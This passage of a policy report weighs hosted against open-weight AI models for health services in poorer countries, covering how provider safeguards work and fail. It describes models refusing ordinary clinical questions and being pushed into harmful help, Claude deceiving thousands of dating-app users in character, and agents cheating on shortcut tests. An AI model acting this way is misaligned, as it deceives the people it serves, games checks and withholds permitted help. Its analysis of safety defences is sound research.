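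A local model gives her more privacy, but police who seize the laptop may still find the plans on it. Gladstein also admits that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the AI assistants that activists need, so this protection is mainly for people with a good computer. China blocked Hugging Face in 2023, so the claim that no one can stop a person downloading a model from a website like it is too strong. People can share copies by other means, but then they have to trust whoever made the copy.

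Vota and Gladstein both favour downloaded weights, but they want to protect different people. A model on a health ministry's server protects the country from losing access because of a decision in Washington. It also lets the ministry read what health workers and patients ask, including patients' questions about abortion or about sex that the law forbids. These patients may be safer with a foreign API than with a national service, and safest with a model on a phone that nobody else uses.

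### Why people run models themselves

*Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence from people who already run their own models. The study collected 52,518 posts from March 2023 to January 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum about running models at home. The researchers used software to sort the posts by topic and closely read the discussions under about 130 of the most active ones.

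Users repeatedly mentioned reliability and privacy. One complained that unannounced changes to an API had broken their work, and another ran a model locally for use in therapy to keep patients' words private. Some users liked experimenting without adding to a bill. One calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest API, though the $20 excludes the cost of the computer itself. Others wanted models that would not refuse requests, including requests for horror stories and erotic role-play.

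Users also said that they or others stuck with closed models because installing the software was hard, and because closed models were generally better and handled more languages well. One user calculated that an Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years to pay for itself compared with OpenAI's service.

These are not low-income users. The forum is in English, and many of its members can afford powerful hardware. The study also can't show how common each motive is, because it covers the busiest discussions. Still, even enthusiasts with good computers found local models difficult to set up. A district health office would have the same trouble with less help, and would care more about the models' weakness in languages.

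### What still comes from abroad

Vota accepts that a country using a downloaded model still depends on others for chips, new base models and security patches. Lelapa AI, a South African company, made InkubaLM, a model with 400 million weights for five African languages. But it rents processors overseas, and its staff work when it is night in Silicon Valley to get time on them. In *You cannot download a data centre*, Sadki (2026) tells health ministries that most developing countries cannot own the hardware but can still control the model. In a statement reported by Third World Network, two civil society coalitions add that open models often need privately owned systems for hosting and distribution. The coalitions want a global public computing facility that researchers in developing countries could use.

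These dependencies take effect more slowly. If a foreign government banned chip exports to Rwanda, a server already in the district hospital would run until it broke. Vota describes the change as swapping the risk of losing a tool today for the risk of missing the next upgrade. A health service can plan for the second risk, and it may not need many upgrades if its model already answers its questions well.

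The supply of new open-weight models could also end. Mozilla's September edition notes that Washington had recently debated a ban and decided against it. People could keep their existing copies under a ban on new releases, but those models would gradually become outdated. Their users could not easily build replacements, partly because the training data is rarely public.

Licences can also limit use. DeepSeek R1's licence allows almost any use. Meta's licence for Llama requires a separate agreement only from companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so this requirement will not affect a health office. Meta's use policy is more relevant because it forbids the unauthorised practice of medicine. A ministry that has approved its health workers and their app should be able to comply, but a small charity giving medical advice through a chatbot might not. Meta cannot see how a local copy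 is used, so it would have to learn of a breach from another source and then go to court.

Controlling a model also doesn't guarantee that people will judge its answers well. Sadki defines sovereignty as the ability to choose a system, leave it and judge it. Moloto (2026), in *The illusion of African AI sovereignty*, responds to a scandal in which South African officials drafted policy with an AI that made things up. Even if the officials had owned the model, somebody would still have needed to check what it wrote.

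### What the model may say

Developers influence a model's answers through training and through a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the software adds before the user's first message. In August 2026 Willison published text from Claude's instructions about the Fable suspension. Under these instructions, Claude is supposed to confirm that the suspension happened and treat the export controls like other current political topics, giving a fair account and no personal opinions. This is reasonable, but it shows that a company can change how its model discusses a political event without retraining the model, even when the event involves the company.

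A business that uses an API usually writes most of the model's instructions, though the developer's training and filters still apply. If the business runs a model locally, it writes all of the instructions, but the developer's training remains in the weights.

Chinese models have the best-known political limits. China's 2023 rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek R1 tends to avoid questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre or answer with the government's position. This behaviour is partly in the weights, so it can persist even when the model runs on a server in Kigali. It probably doesn't matter for a question about malaria, but it matters more for a school that uses the model to teach history or a newspaper that uses it to summarise news about Chinese loans.

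American models also have limits set by their makers. For a health office, the most important ones concern subjects such as contraception, abortion and drug use, on which a model may be too cautious or assume that American law applies. The office should test models on these subjects in the languages its health workers use.

Access to the weights makes these limits easier to remove. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek R1 that it had trained further to answer questions the original avoided. The developer of a closed model can prevent customers from retraining it in this way. A school in Malawi is unlikely to have the money or skills to retrain a model of that size, but it can use a version that someone else has published.

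## How safeguards on hosted models work and where they fail

A company that runs a model on its own servers can check a request several times before the user sees an answer, and can review the account's requests later. Suppose a health worker in the Rwandan district asks, in Kinyarwanda, how much of a certain pesticide is dangerous to a child who has just swallowed some. The question is urgent and legitimate, but it mentions a child, a poison and a dose, so it looks a lot like one that a safeguard should stop.

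### From a request to a ban

The first safeguard applies when the health office opens its account. The provider checks the office's payment details, phone number and country, and can keep checking where the office's requests come from.

The question first goes through an input filter. This is usually a classifier, a small model that scores text for signs of particular harms, such as fraud or weapons. If the score is high, the service can refuse at once, run a slower, more careful check, or send the question to a different model.

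If the question gets through, the main model either answers or refuses, depending on its safety training. An output filter then checks the answer, which can catch a harmful reply to a question that looked harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that evaluate answers before or after delivery. Checking before delivery can block the answer but makes the user wait longer, while a later check can only be used as evidence against the account.

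The provider also looks for patterns across many requests. Thousands of friendly messages to strangers from one customer may be a scam, even though each message is innocent on its own. Anthropic uses software that summarises large numbers of conversations so investigators can find such patterns. The provider can then warn the customer, limit the account or ban it.

Companies that host other developers' open-weight models usually do less. The table shows typical practice, though large cloud companies may offer more.

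| Step | Closed model from its developer | Hosted open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Account check | Payment, country, sometimes identity | Mostly payment |
| Input filter | Usual | Often absent unless the customer adds a guard model |
| Model's own refusal | Yes | Yes, unless the host offers an uncensored model |
| Output filter | Common for the most serious harms | Often absent |
| Review across requests | Specialist staff and software | Often limited to spam and payment fraud |
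| Warning or ban | Yes | Yes, but other hosts may sell the same model |

A developer's API and its chat product can also have different safeguards, partly because API customers normally write their own system prompts. The health office should therefore test its questions through the API it plans to use, which may respond differently from the free chat app a nurse has tried. Some API customers also have contracts under which the provider keeps none of their text, which makes later review nearly impossible. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists abuse of these contracts among the ways that researchers linked to hostile states got around its controls.

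This doesn't mean that API customers are more dangerous. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. Accounts that used only the chat product, only the API or only coding tools had about the same risk scores.

### What providers have caught

In July 2026 OpenAI reported that it had banned a network of accounts run from Cambodia, probably in or around the border city of Poipet. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), the scammers used ChatGPT to write and translate messages from invented lovers, investment experts and police officers. They may have contacted hundreds of people, and their messages mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars, though OpenAI could not confirm the losses. OpenAI began investigating after a tip from WhatsApp, so safeguards on a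 hosted model may depend on what another company notices.

Some of the people typing the messages may have been victims too. Users in the network kept records of workers' debts and fines, and some conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts. A ban does not free these workers, though OpenAI also passed information to the authorities.

Some targets are outside rich countries. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes another Cambodian network, which posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) covers networks that probably came from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria.

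The largest fraud in Anthropic's September report involved a Chinese studio with more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people and exchanged messages with at least 25,000 real ones, who believed they were talking to humans. It produced about 2.36 million messages, or roughly 94 per person. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled, including some in which the user disclosed a serious illness. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play and showed neither the deception nor the payments. Checks on single requests are poorly suited to catching this kind of fraud, and the review across accounts caught it only after thousands of people had been deceived.

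Safeguards also fail on plainly harmful requests. Claude refused to write a weekly report on suppressing unrest for a student at a Chinese police academy, but after further prompting produced guidance naming ten private citizens as targets for control. In another case it helped over many sessions without any intervention. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly". OpenAI had similarly mixed results with two Chinese influence campaigns. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident but wrote many of the other posts. The posts attracted little attention.

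A ban works only if the customer still needs the service and can't easily come back. One Claude subscriber, probably a consultant in Mali, a low-income country, used the model to build a phone surveillance system for the state intelligence service that covered about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, which ended the use of Claude in the work, but the finished system runs on local models, so the ban did not affect it.

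Other customers open new accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported in May that hacking groups were automating registration and pooling accounts at several AI companies. One of these groups mainly targets governments in South and Southeast Asia. Google responds by looking for technical signs that many accounts belong to the same operation.

None of these reports can show what share of misuse providers catch, because a company that bans 800 abusive accounts may have missed 80 others or 80,000. Companies also choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says its cases are not typical. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that offenders may use different models at different stages of an operation, so each provider may see only part of it.

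Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. Guru and colleagues found that the share of banned accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% to 56% between the two halves of their study year, but they accept that better detection may have contributed. Bengio and colleagues found little systematic data on how common AI-assisted crime is or how much damage it does. With the provider's permission, outside testers could run realistic fake scam accounts and count how many the provider stops, which would at least give a detection rate for those accounts.

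### Weaker protection in some languages

Safety training and filters both depend on examples, most of which are in English. In 2023 Yong and colleagues found that GPT-4's safeguards could fail when harmful requests were in languages with little training data. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) cites a finding by Deng and colleagues that models were more likely to give harmful answers in such languages. Those models are now old, but newer tests still find a gap.

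The gap in safety between English and other languages varies greatly between tests. *LSR* (2026) found that models refused about 90% of harmful requests in English but only 35% to 55% in four West African languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), a joint test by government AI institutes that included Kenya's representatives, found a much smaller gap. It tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, and the share of acceptable answers in every language was within about 10–15% of the English result. Protection was weakest against attempts to override the models' instructions. In some languages, including Swahili and Telugu, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful answer.

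*LSR* counted refusals, while Vij and colleagues had people judge whether each answer was safe and relevant. Vij and colleagues also included languages with far more training data, such as French and Japanese, although Swahili's results fell within the same range. Their results come from one run per language on two 2024 models, so they are not a reliable guide to the models an office would buy today.

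A model that does not refuse a harmful request may still produce nonsense if it writes the language badly. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on about 1,000 prompts in each of ten African languages and found that they often failed to help with harmful requests only because their answers were too poor to use. This protection disappears as models learn the language, so the fine-tuning that makes a model useful in Wolof could also make its harmful answers more useful.

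Safeguards can also fail for reasons other than a model's poor grasp of a language. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that, in languages with less training data, models often answered harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The paper also found that harmful requests could still be identified from the models' internal calculations. The models seem to detect the harm but not act on it, so developers may be able to improve refusals without first training the models to recognize harm in each language.

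Separate filters have the same weakness. Azime and colleagues tested how well guard models sort prompts into safe and unsafe, using F1, a score that falls when a filter misses harmful prompts or flags harmless ones. Nearly half the models scored 53.1% or less. Random guessing would score about 50%, because about half the prompts were safe. By contrast, *UbuntuGuard* (2026) reports scores of up to 98.56% for filters in an English test, and warns that English results give a misleading picture of protection in African languages.

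Some low scores have more to do with a filter's purpose than with language. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) found that Google's guard model ShieldGemma flagged 6% of misinformation prompts in English, 2% in Nepali and none in Igbo. ShieldGemma caught so few prompts even in English that it is the wrong tool for filtering misinformation in any language.

General-purpose models, both open and closed, did better than guard models in the *AfriGuard* test, so a health office could use one as a filter. In the earlier cost example, having GPT-6 Luna reread every question and answer would add about $45 a month. It would also send the text to a second company if the main model came from a different provider. Open weights offer another option. Azime and colleagues trained small guard models on their African data, and these performed about as well as models up to 30 times larger.

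Kinyarwanda is not one of the ten *AfriGuard* languages, so the office would still have to run its own test. Providers may have few real conversations to learn from, because Bengio and colleagues estimate that across much of Africa fewer than 10% of people use AI.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate filter raises mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a service receives a million requests, 100 of them malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

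The filter catches 95 malicious requests and flags about 1,000 innocent ones, so only 9% of its alarms are correct. If the million requests were all in a language in which the filter wrongly flagged three times as many innocent requests, it would raise about 3,000 false alarms, and only 3% of its alarms would be correct.

Looking at whole accounts helps a great deal. Suppose the million requests come from 50,000 accounts that send 20 each, and five of these accounts send all the malicious ones. If the provider investigates only accounts with at least two alarms, it will almost certainly find all five. The chance that an innocent account has two or more alarms is about:

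190 × (error rate)²

There are 190 ways to pick two requests out of 20, and each pair has to go wrong twice.

| | 0.1% wrongly flagged | 0.3% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests caught | 95 | 95 |
| False alarms | about 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 9% | 3% |
| Innocent accounts with two or more alarms | about 9 | about 80 |

The account rule cuts the number of innocent people under suspicion from about 1,000 to nine. But it also widens the language gap, because tripling the filter's error rate multiplies the number of wrongly suspected accounts by nearly nine.

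The calculation also wrongly assumes that false alarms are random. A midwife who asks every week about bleeding after birth may set off the same filter each time, and after a month her record may look worse than a careful scammer's.

If all 500 of the health office's workers shared one API account, the provider would see all their false alarms as coming from a single customer. In the earlier example, the workers send 300,000 requests a month, which would cause 300 false alarms at the lower error rate and 900, or about 30 a day, at the higher one. Some APIs let a customer attach an anonymous code for each user, so the provider can act against one person without cutting off the whole district. The office should use these codes if they are available, and tell the provider in advance what its service does.

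### Identity checks and appeals

A provider can ask the owner of a suspicious account for proof of identity. Anthropic may do this when it sees signs of unauthorised resale or of use from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans accounts that fail the check. These checks make it harder for banned customers to return, and they affect few people if the signs are reliable.

Some signs of abuse are less reliable in poor countries. Mobile operators often give many customers the same internet address, so one abuser can make the others look suspicious. People use VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to get around their government's blocks, but OpenAI found that the Chinese influence operators also used VPNs to reach ChatGPT. A family or a group of students may also share one phone and account.

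Honest users may then be unable to pass the identity check. The World Bank estimated in the early 2020s that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity, and many others have documents that a foreign company's software can't read. A strict check may be more effective at excluding refugees than at excluding professional criminals, who can buy stolen or forged documents.

An institution can solve much of this problem. If the provider verifies the health office, 500 workers can use the service without showing their own documents. A school or charity could do the same, though it would then be responsible for what its users do. A refugee or a self-employed developer has no such institution, so their only option may be a local model or a host that checks only payment.

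Providers will probably check users' institutions more often for sensitive subjects. Anthropic concluded from several biology cases that a classifier can't reliably tell from a technical request whether a user wants to make a medicine or a poison. It argues that only trusted users should have access to the most advanced biological capabilities. Guru and colleagues describe a similar programme for people who defend computer networks. A public laboratory in Malawi may have as good a reason to use such a model as one in Boston, but fewer of the credentials that an American company recognises. Providers could let a health ministry or a regional body such as the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention vouch for such laboratories.

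People also need a way to challenge mistakes in their own language, since an English appeals process is little use to a health worker who writes only in Kinyarwanda. A reviewer who can't read the disputed messages has to rely on machine translation, which may repeat the filter's error. Hiring reviewers for every language would be expensive, but the provider could pay a local organisation to handle appeals in the languages where its filters make the most mistakes. The health office should also ask for a named contact and a reply deadline in its contract, because a ban that takes three weeks to reverse interrupts work for as long as the suspension of Fable did.

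### Refusing the wrong questions

Health workers are more likely to have a question refused than to be banned, and some models often refuse harmless questions in languages they handle badly. In the worst result in *IndicSafe* (2026), a Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi. This figure doesn't predict how often a model would refuse ordinary clinical questions, because it is an extreme case and many of the benchmark's prompts are about sensitive subjects.

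But ordinary questions from health workers and farmers can be sensitive too. Misoprostol treats dangerous bleeding after birth and can also end a pregnancy. A health worker has to ask about sexual abuse to help a child who has suffered it. Farmers have legitimate questions about rat poison, pesticides and ammonium nitrate, which is both a fertiliser and an ingredient in explosives. A filter that reacts to single words will block many of these questions, especially if it was trained on few harmless examples in the user's language.

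A city user who gets a needless refusal usually loses only a minute or so, because they can rephrase the question or look elsewhere. The health worker with the poisoned child may have nobody else to ask. Vij and colleagues found that refusals in most languages came with reasons or an ethical alternative, which is better than a bare "no" but doesn't tell her what to do for the child. Her app should show the emergency page of the national guidelines whenever the model refuses.

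The office can measure this problem before it signs a contract by putting a few hundred real questions to each model in both Kinyarwanda and English, having clinicians mark the needless refusals, and comparing the rates. If a closed model refuses too often, the office can ask the developer to adjust its filters, though the developer may not agree to do so for a small customer. With a hosted open-weight model, the office can look for a host with different filters or choose its own guard model.

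### Abilities that leave through the API

Developers can copy some of a hosted model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer collects one model's answers and trains another model on them. The technique is common and often legitimate. Researchers did something similar on a small scale when they used GPT-4.1's translations to improve Gemma in African languages.

Anthropic attributes campaigns on a far larger scale to seven Chinese AI developers, which do not have permission to use Claude. It counted more than 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July 2026, made through thousands of fraudulent accounts, and says Alibaba used the answers to train its Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has a commercial reason to object. Google has seen smaller attempts. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's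 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes more than 100,000 prompts that seemed designed to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google detected them as they arrived and limited what the sender could learn.

A model distilled from Claude, meaning one trained on Claude's answers, can gain some of its abilities without its safeguards. The filters and account reviews stay on Claude's servers, and the new model refuses harmful requests only if its developer trains it to. Anthropic's experiments suggest that distillation can increase dangerous abilities in biology and hacking even when few of the collected answers concern those subjects, because better general reasoning helps with both. If the developer then publishes the weights, some of the abilities that structured access was protecting become available to everyone.

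Safeguards can still slow this down. Staff at Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, tried to collect Fable's answers on cybersecurity but gave up because its filters spoiled the results. They switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model, whose safeguards they considered weaker. Strict filters on one model therefore achieve less if a similar model is easier to copy.

Poor countries may also benefit from this leak. Sunbird AI built one of its new models for Uganda's languages on Qwen 3.5, so if Anthropic is right, that model may have gained some of its ability from Claude. Sunbird can put it on a laptop in a village without asking Anthropic or Qwen's developer.

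The same investigation gives offices a reason to check which model answers their questions. Anthropic found that Moonshot had secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own Kimi model. DeepSeek did the same with some of its users' requests. An office that tested Kimi through Moonshot's service could therefore have been testing Claude, with Claude's safeguards, and the Kimi weights it later downloaded might have behaved quite differently.

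## How open-weight models lose their safety training

When the health office downloads an open-weight model, the only safeguard that comes with it is the safety training in the weights. Some people remove this training on purpose. Developers can also damage it by accident, for example by fine-tuning the model on harmless questions in Kinyarwanda, and they may not notice unless they test for it.

### Why refusals are easy to remove

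A language model gains most of its knowledge from its original training text, some of which covers poisons, weapons and fraud. Developers later train it to refuse harmful requests, using far fewer examples. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of the knowledge in place. Someone who can change the weights therefore only has to train the model to stop refusing, which takes much less data and computing than teaching a model chemistry.

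In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) notes that removing a model's refusals leaves much of its underlying ability accessible, and that uncensored versions of nearly every popular model appear within days of its release.

A model can also lose its safety training by accident, for a similar reason. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to fit the new examples, and nothing in the process protects behaviour that those examples don't include. If a developer uses 1,000 questions that all have helpful answers, the model is trained to answer every time and sees no examples of refusing.

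### What ten examples did in 2023

The best-known demonstration is *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, by Qi and colleagues (2023). They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, on ten harmful examples. This cost less than $0.20, and the model then answered most of the harmful requests in their test. Fine-tuning had the same effect on Meta's open-weight Llama 2. Both models are now obsolete, but the experiment showed that keeping a model's weights on a server does not protect its safety training if customers can fine-tune it.

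Fine-tuning services have since added checks. By 2025 OpenAI screened customers' training examples and tested each finished model in 13 categories of harm before the customer could use it. The test matters more than the screening, because examples that look harmless can still weaken a model's refusals. Developers who fine-tune a downloaded model have to run such a test themselves.

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on Alpaca, a public collection of harmless, everyday instructions and answers. The share of test requests that received a fully harmful answer rose from about 6% to 32% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16% for Llama 2.

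### Fine-tuning in other languages

In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) measured this accidental loss across languages. They generated 1,000 harmless examples in English and translated them into eight other languages, including Hindi and Tagalog. They fine-tuned six open-weight models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights on each language version. They then gave every model 440 harmful requests, both in English and in the language of its fine-tuning, and counted how often it complied. The table shows some results for the smallest models.

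| Model | English test, original | English test, tuned in English | English test, tuned in Hindi | Hindi test, original | Hindi test, tuned in Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | 76.8% | 16.6% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.5% | 38.4% | 50.5% | 23.0% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | 36.5% | 42.3% | 4.8% |

Gemma complied with more than twice as many English requests after fine-tuning in either language. After fine-tuning in Hindi, Llama complied more often in English but less often in Hindi. Qwen complied less often in every test, but it also became less willing to carry out ordinary requests, so Hawkins and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning damaged the model as a whole.

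The models with 3 or 4 billion weights generally changed less, but after fine-tuning in Portuguese, the larger Gemma complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Most of its versions fine-tuned in languages other than English did slightly better than the original on the English test, so a developer who adapted the model to a local language and tested only in English would probably have concluded that fine-tuning had made it safer.

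A model's general ability also doesn't show whether it has kept its safety training. In some models, compliance with harmful requests rose while scores on a knowledge test stayed the same or fell. Gentler training reduced the loss of safety but did not prevent it. With a more cautious setting, the small Gemma tuned in Hindi complied with 44.8% of harmful English requests instead of 76.8%, still well above the 30.2% before tuning.

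The study includes no African language, so it gives no figure for Kinyarwanda. Real adaptations such as Sunflower also involve far more training than the study's 1,000 examples, which could weaken refusals further.

How much the loss of safety training matters depends on who uses the model. The office's 500 health workers are unlikely to ask for help with a crime, and their employer knows who they are. A public text line or school tutor also has to respond safely when a teenager asks about self-harm, and a weakened model could directly harm that teenager.

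### When a refusal is only a failure to understand

Answers too poor to be harmful, like those in the *AfriGuard* tests, also make the loss of safety training harder to measure. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) compared six models on 400 English prompts and their translations into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Most of the models refused the translated prompts less often, and much of what looked like safety was a failure to engage with the question. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) found the same problem in Hausa, where it was impossible to tell from the refusal rate whether a model was safe or just too weak in the language to comply.

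Some of the increase after fine-tuning may therefore come from better understanding. Hawkins and colleagues consider this possible because their models usually complied less often in other languages than in English before fine-tuning. The danger to users is the same either way, but the remedy differs. A model that has lost its refusals needs protection during fine-tuning, whereas one that never properly learned to refuse in Hausa needs new examples in Hausa.

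Training models on new safety examples seems to work. Azime and colleagues fine-tuned small models on safety examples in African languages, and the models moved from useless answers towards proper refusals or safer suggestions. One model, Tiny Aya Earth, also raised its F1 score for sorting prompts into safe and unsafe from 75.5% to 86.8%.

The Rwandan office should test the model in Kinyarwanda and English, before and after fine-tuning. Kinyarwanda speakers can sort the answers into refusals, harmful help and answers that miss the point. If fewer answers miss the point after fine-tuning but more give harmful help, the model's Kinyarwanda has improved faster than its ability to refuse harmful requests in that language.

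### Guard models can lose their training too

An office might also want to fine-tune a guard model, since most are weak in African languages. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 ordinary examples from the Alpaca dataset. IBM's Granite Guardian refused 17 of 20 harmful prompts before fine-tuning, but afterwards it refused none and produced incoherent text. WildGuard's refusals fell from seven to one, while those of Meta's LlamaGuard rose from one to three.

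Twenty prompts is a very small test, and counting refusals is an odd way to judge a guard model, whose main job is to label requests. This may be why LlamaGuard "refused" only one prompt before anyone had changed it. A larger test of WildGuard, across four public benchmarks, is more convincing. The share of harmful prompts that succeeded rose from 9.2% to 17.1%.

Hossain and colleagues think guard models are especially fragile because they store the difference between harmful and harmless text in a small part of their internal calculations, which new training can easily overwrite. Their remedy penalises changes to that part during fine-tuning. It brought Granite Guardian back to 15 refusals out of 20 and reduced WildGuard's failure rate to 3.6%, lower than before fine-tuning.

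The choice of training data probably matters as much. Azime and colleagues trained their guard models on safety data, whereas training on everyday instructions teaches a guard model nothing about filtering. An office can also train its guard model on safety data, but it shouldn't put that model through the same general training as its main model.

### Replaying safety examples

A developer can reduce accidental loss of safety training by mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data, so that the model keeps training on refusals. But companies rarely publish the safety examples they used, even when they publish the weights.

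Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, have the model generate its own examples to help preserve its safety training during fine-tuning. It writes requests like those it learned to refuse, covering 38 subjects from fraud to self-harm, and answers them. A guard model checks the answers, and unsafe ones are replaced with refusals. These pairs of requests and answers make up a tenth of the fine-tuning data.

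The table shows the share of harmful test requests that received an unsafe answer. The last two columns are averages over five separate rounds of fine-tuning on subjects including maths and medical exam questions.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.60% | 0.95% | 0.50% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.73% | 6.28% | 0.58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.39% | 16.41% | 10.70% |
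| Mistral 7B | 37.25% | 45.54% | 13.68% |

With replay, all four models were safer after fine-tuning than before it. For Llama 3, most of the gain came from correcting the unsafe answers. When Fang and colleagues discarded those answers instead, Llama 3 scored 4.99%. The results may somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because WildGuard both flagged the answers for correction and graded the final models.

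Producing and checking the examples took about 13 minutes on one Nvidia H100 processor and cost less than $1, assuming a rent of $4 an hour. A developer can reuse them for later projects. Accuracy on the new task usually fell by less than one percentage point, but in some cases it fell further. Mistral's score on medical exam questions dropped from 56.9% to 52.7%, which would matter to a health office. Fang and colleagues measured only accuracy and harm, so an office would have to check for itself whether replay makes a model refuse more harmless questions.

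More safety data is not always better. After maths training, Llama 3's rate of unsafe answers on the hardest test was 0.86% when replay examples made up 10% of the data, but 8.07% when they made up 30%. Ready-made safety data can also make a model less safe. Mixing in BeaverTails, a public dataset, raised Llama 3's average score to 31.6%, five times as high as with no safety data. Another dataset, AEGIS, made three of the models safer but OLMo 2 less safe.

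These experiments were all in English. The office would probably also need replay examples in Kinyarwanda, and a model that writes Kinyarwanda badly can't produce good ones. Translating English examples is awkward because many language models refuse to translate harmful requests. Hawkins and colleagues ran into this problem, so they used Google Translate and had native speakers correct the results. A few hundred corrected examples would be a modest expense compared with the translators and data collection that a language project already needs.

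### Screening the training data

Another option is to remove the examples that do the most damage. In *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) compare the model's internal activity on each example with its activity on known safe and unsafe answers, then keep the fifth of the data that looks safest. They found that the parts of a model most important for safety differ somewhat between languages, so a screen designed for English may miss harmful examples in another language.

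Models fine-tuned on the screened data gave about 60% fewer harmful answers than models fine-tuned on a random fifth. That figure is an average over two very different collections. The reduction was about 82% when the data came from examples already labelled as safe in a safety dataset. It was about 39% when the data came from Aya, a collection of general instructions and answers in many languages, which is closer to what a health office would use.

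Discarding four-fifths of the data is also a serious loss in a language with little text. A team in Orange's position with Wolof needs nearly all the data it has. It could remove a smaller share, but the benefit would probably be smaller too. Replay looks like the better first choice because it adds examples instead of removing them.

### How safe open-weight models are before anyone changes them

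Open-weight models also differ widely in safety before any fine-tuning. In the replay table, unmodified Mistral gave unsafe answers to 37% of harmful requests, and unmodified OLMo 2 to 0.6%. This gap is far larger than the effect of fine-tuning either model. An office that wants a safe local model should therefore start by choosing one that rarely gives unsafe answers before fine-tuning.

Those models date from 2024, but newer tests still find large differences between models. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 78 models, on 1 December 2026. In the company's November contest, thousands of people tried to make 24 models break their rules. OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Terra broke its rules in 0.3% of attempts, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, from Nvidia's open-weight family, in 11.4%.

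The difference grows when someone keeps trying. If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and each attempt is independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

After ten attempts, this comes to about 3% for Terra and 70% for Nemotron. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from their failures and some requests are harder than others, so the figures are only a rough guide. Someone running a local model can usually keep trying, because no provider is monitoring the account.

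Keeping a model closed does not make it safe, although Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that open models fared worst in the tracker. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, a closed model, cheated in 62.8% of the tracker's tests for improper shortcuts, compared with 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Closed models also vary in how easily they can be made to help with crimes, which is a different fault from cheating on a task. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI tested how much it would cost to make four closed models assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300.

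Comparisons like these often measure more than safety training. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models on how well they refuse harmful requests and answer similar harmless ones. It tests closed models through their developers' services, and open-weight models locally with no separate filters. This is a sensible way to compare what a determined offender could get from each, but it is less useful to a health office, which could add a guard model to an open-weight model and get a better result than the index suggests.

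A determined offender can also avoid the refusals by downloading an uncensored version. An unmodified model's refusals therefore matter most in services whose users can't change the weights, such as a chatbot for patients or pupils. For those services, a model that fails in 11% of hostile attempts is a poor choice without extra filters, but one with a much lower failure rate may be good enough.

### Removing dangerous material before training

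Developers can also try to make a model safer to release, for example by removing dangerous material from its training data so that it has less harmful knowledge for anyone to uncover. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* describes this as more robust than trying to remove such knowledge from a finished model, which others can reverse by fine-tuning the model on fewer than 100 examples.

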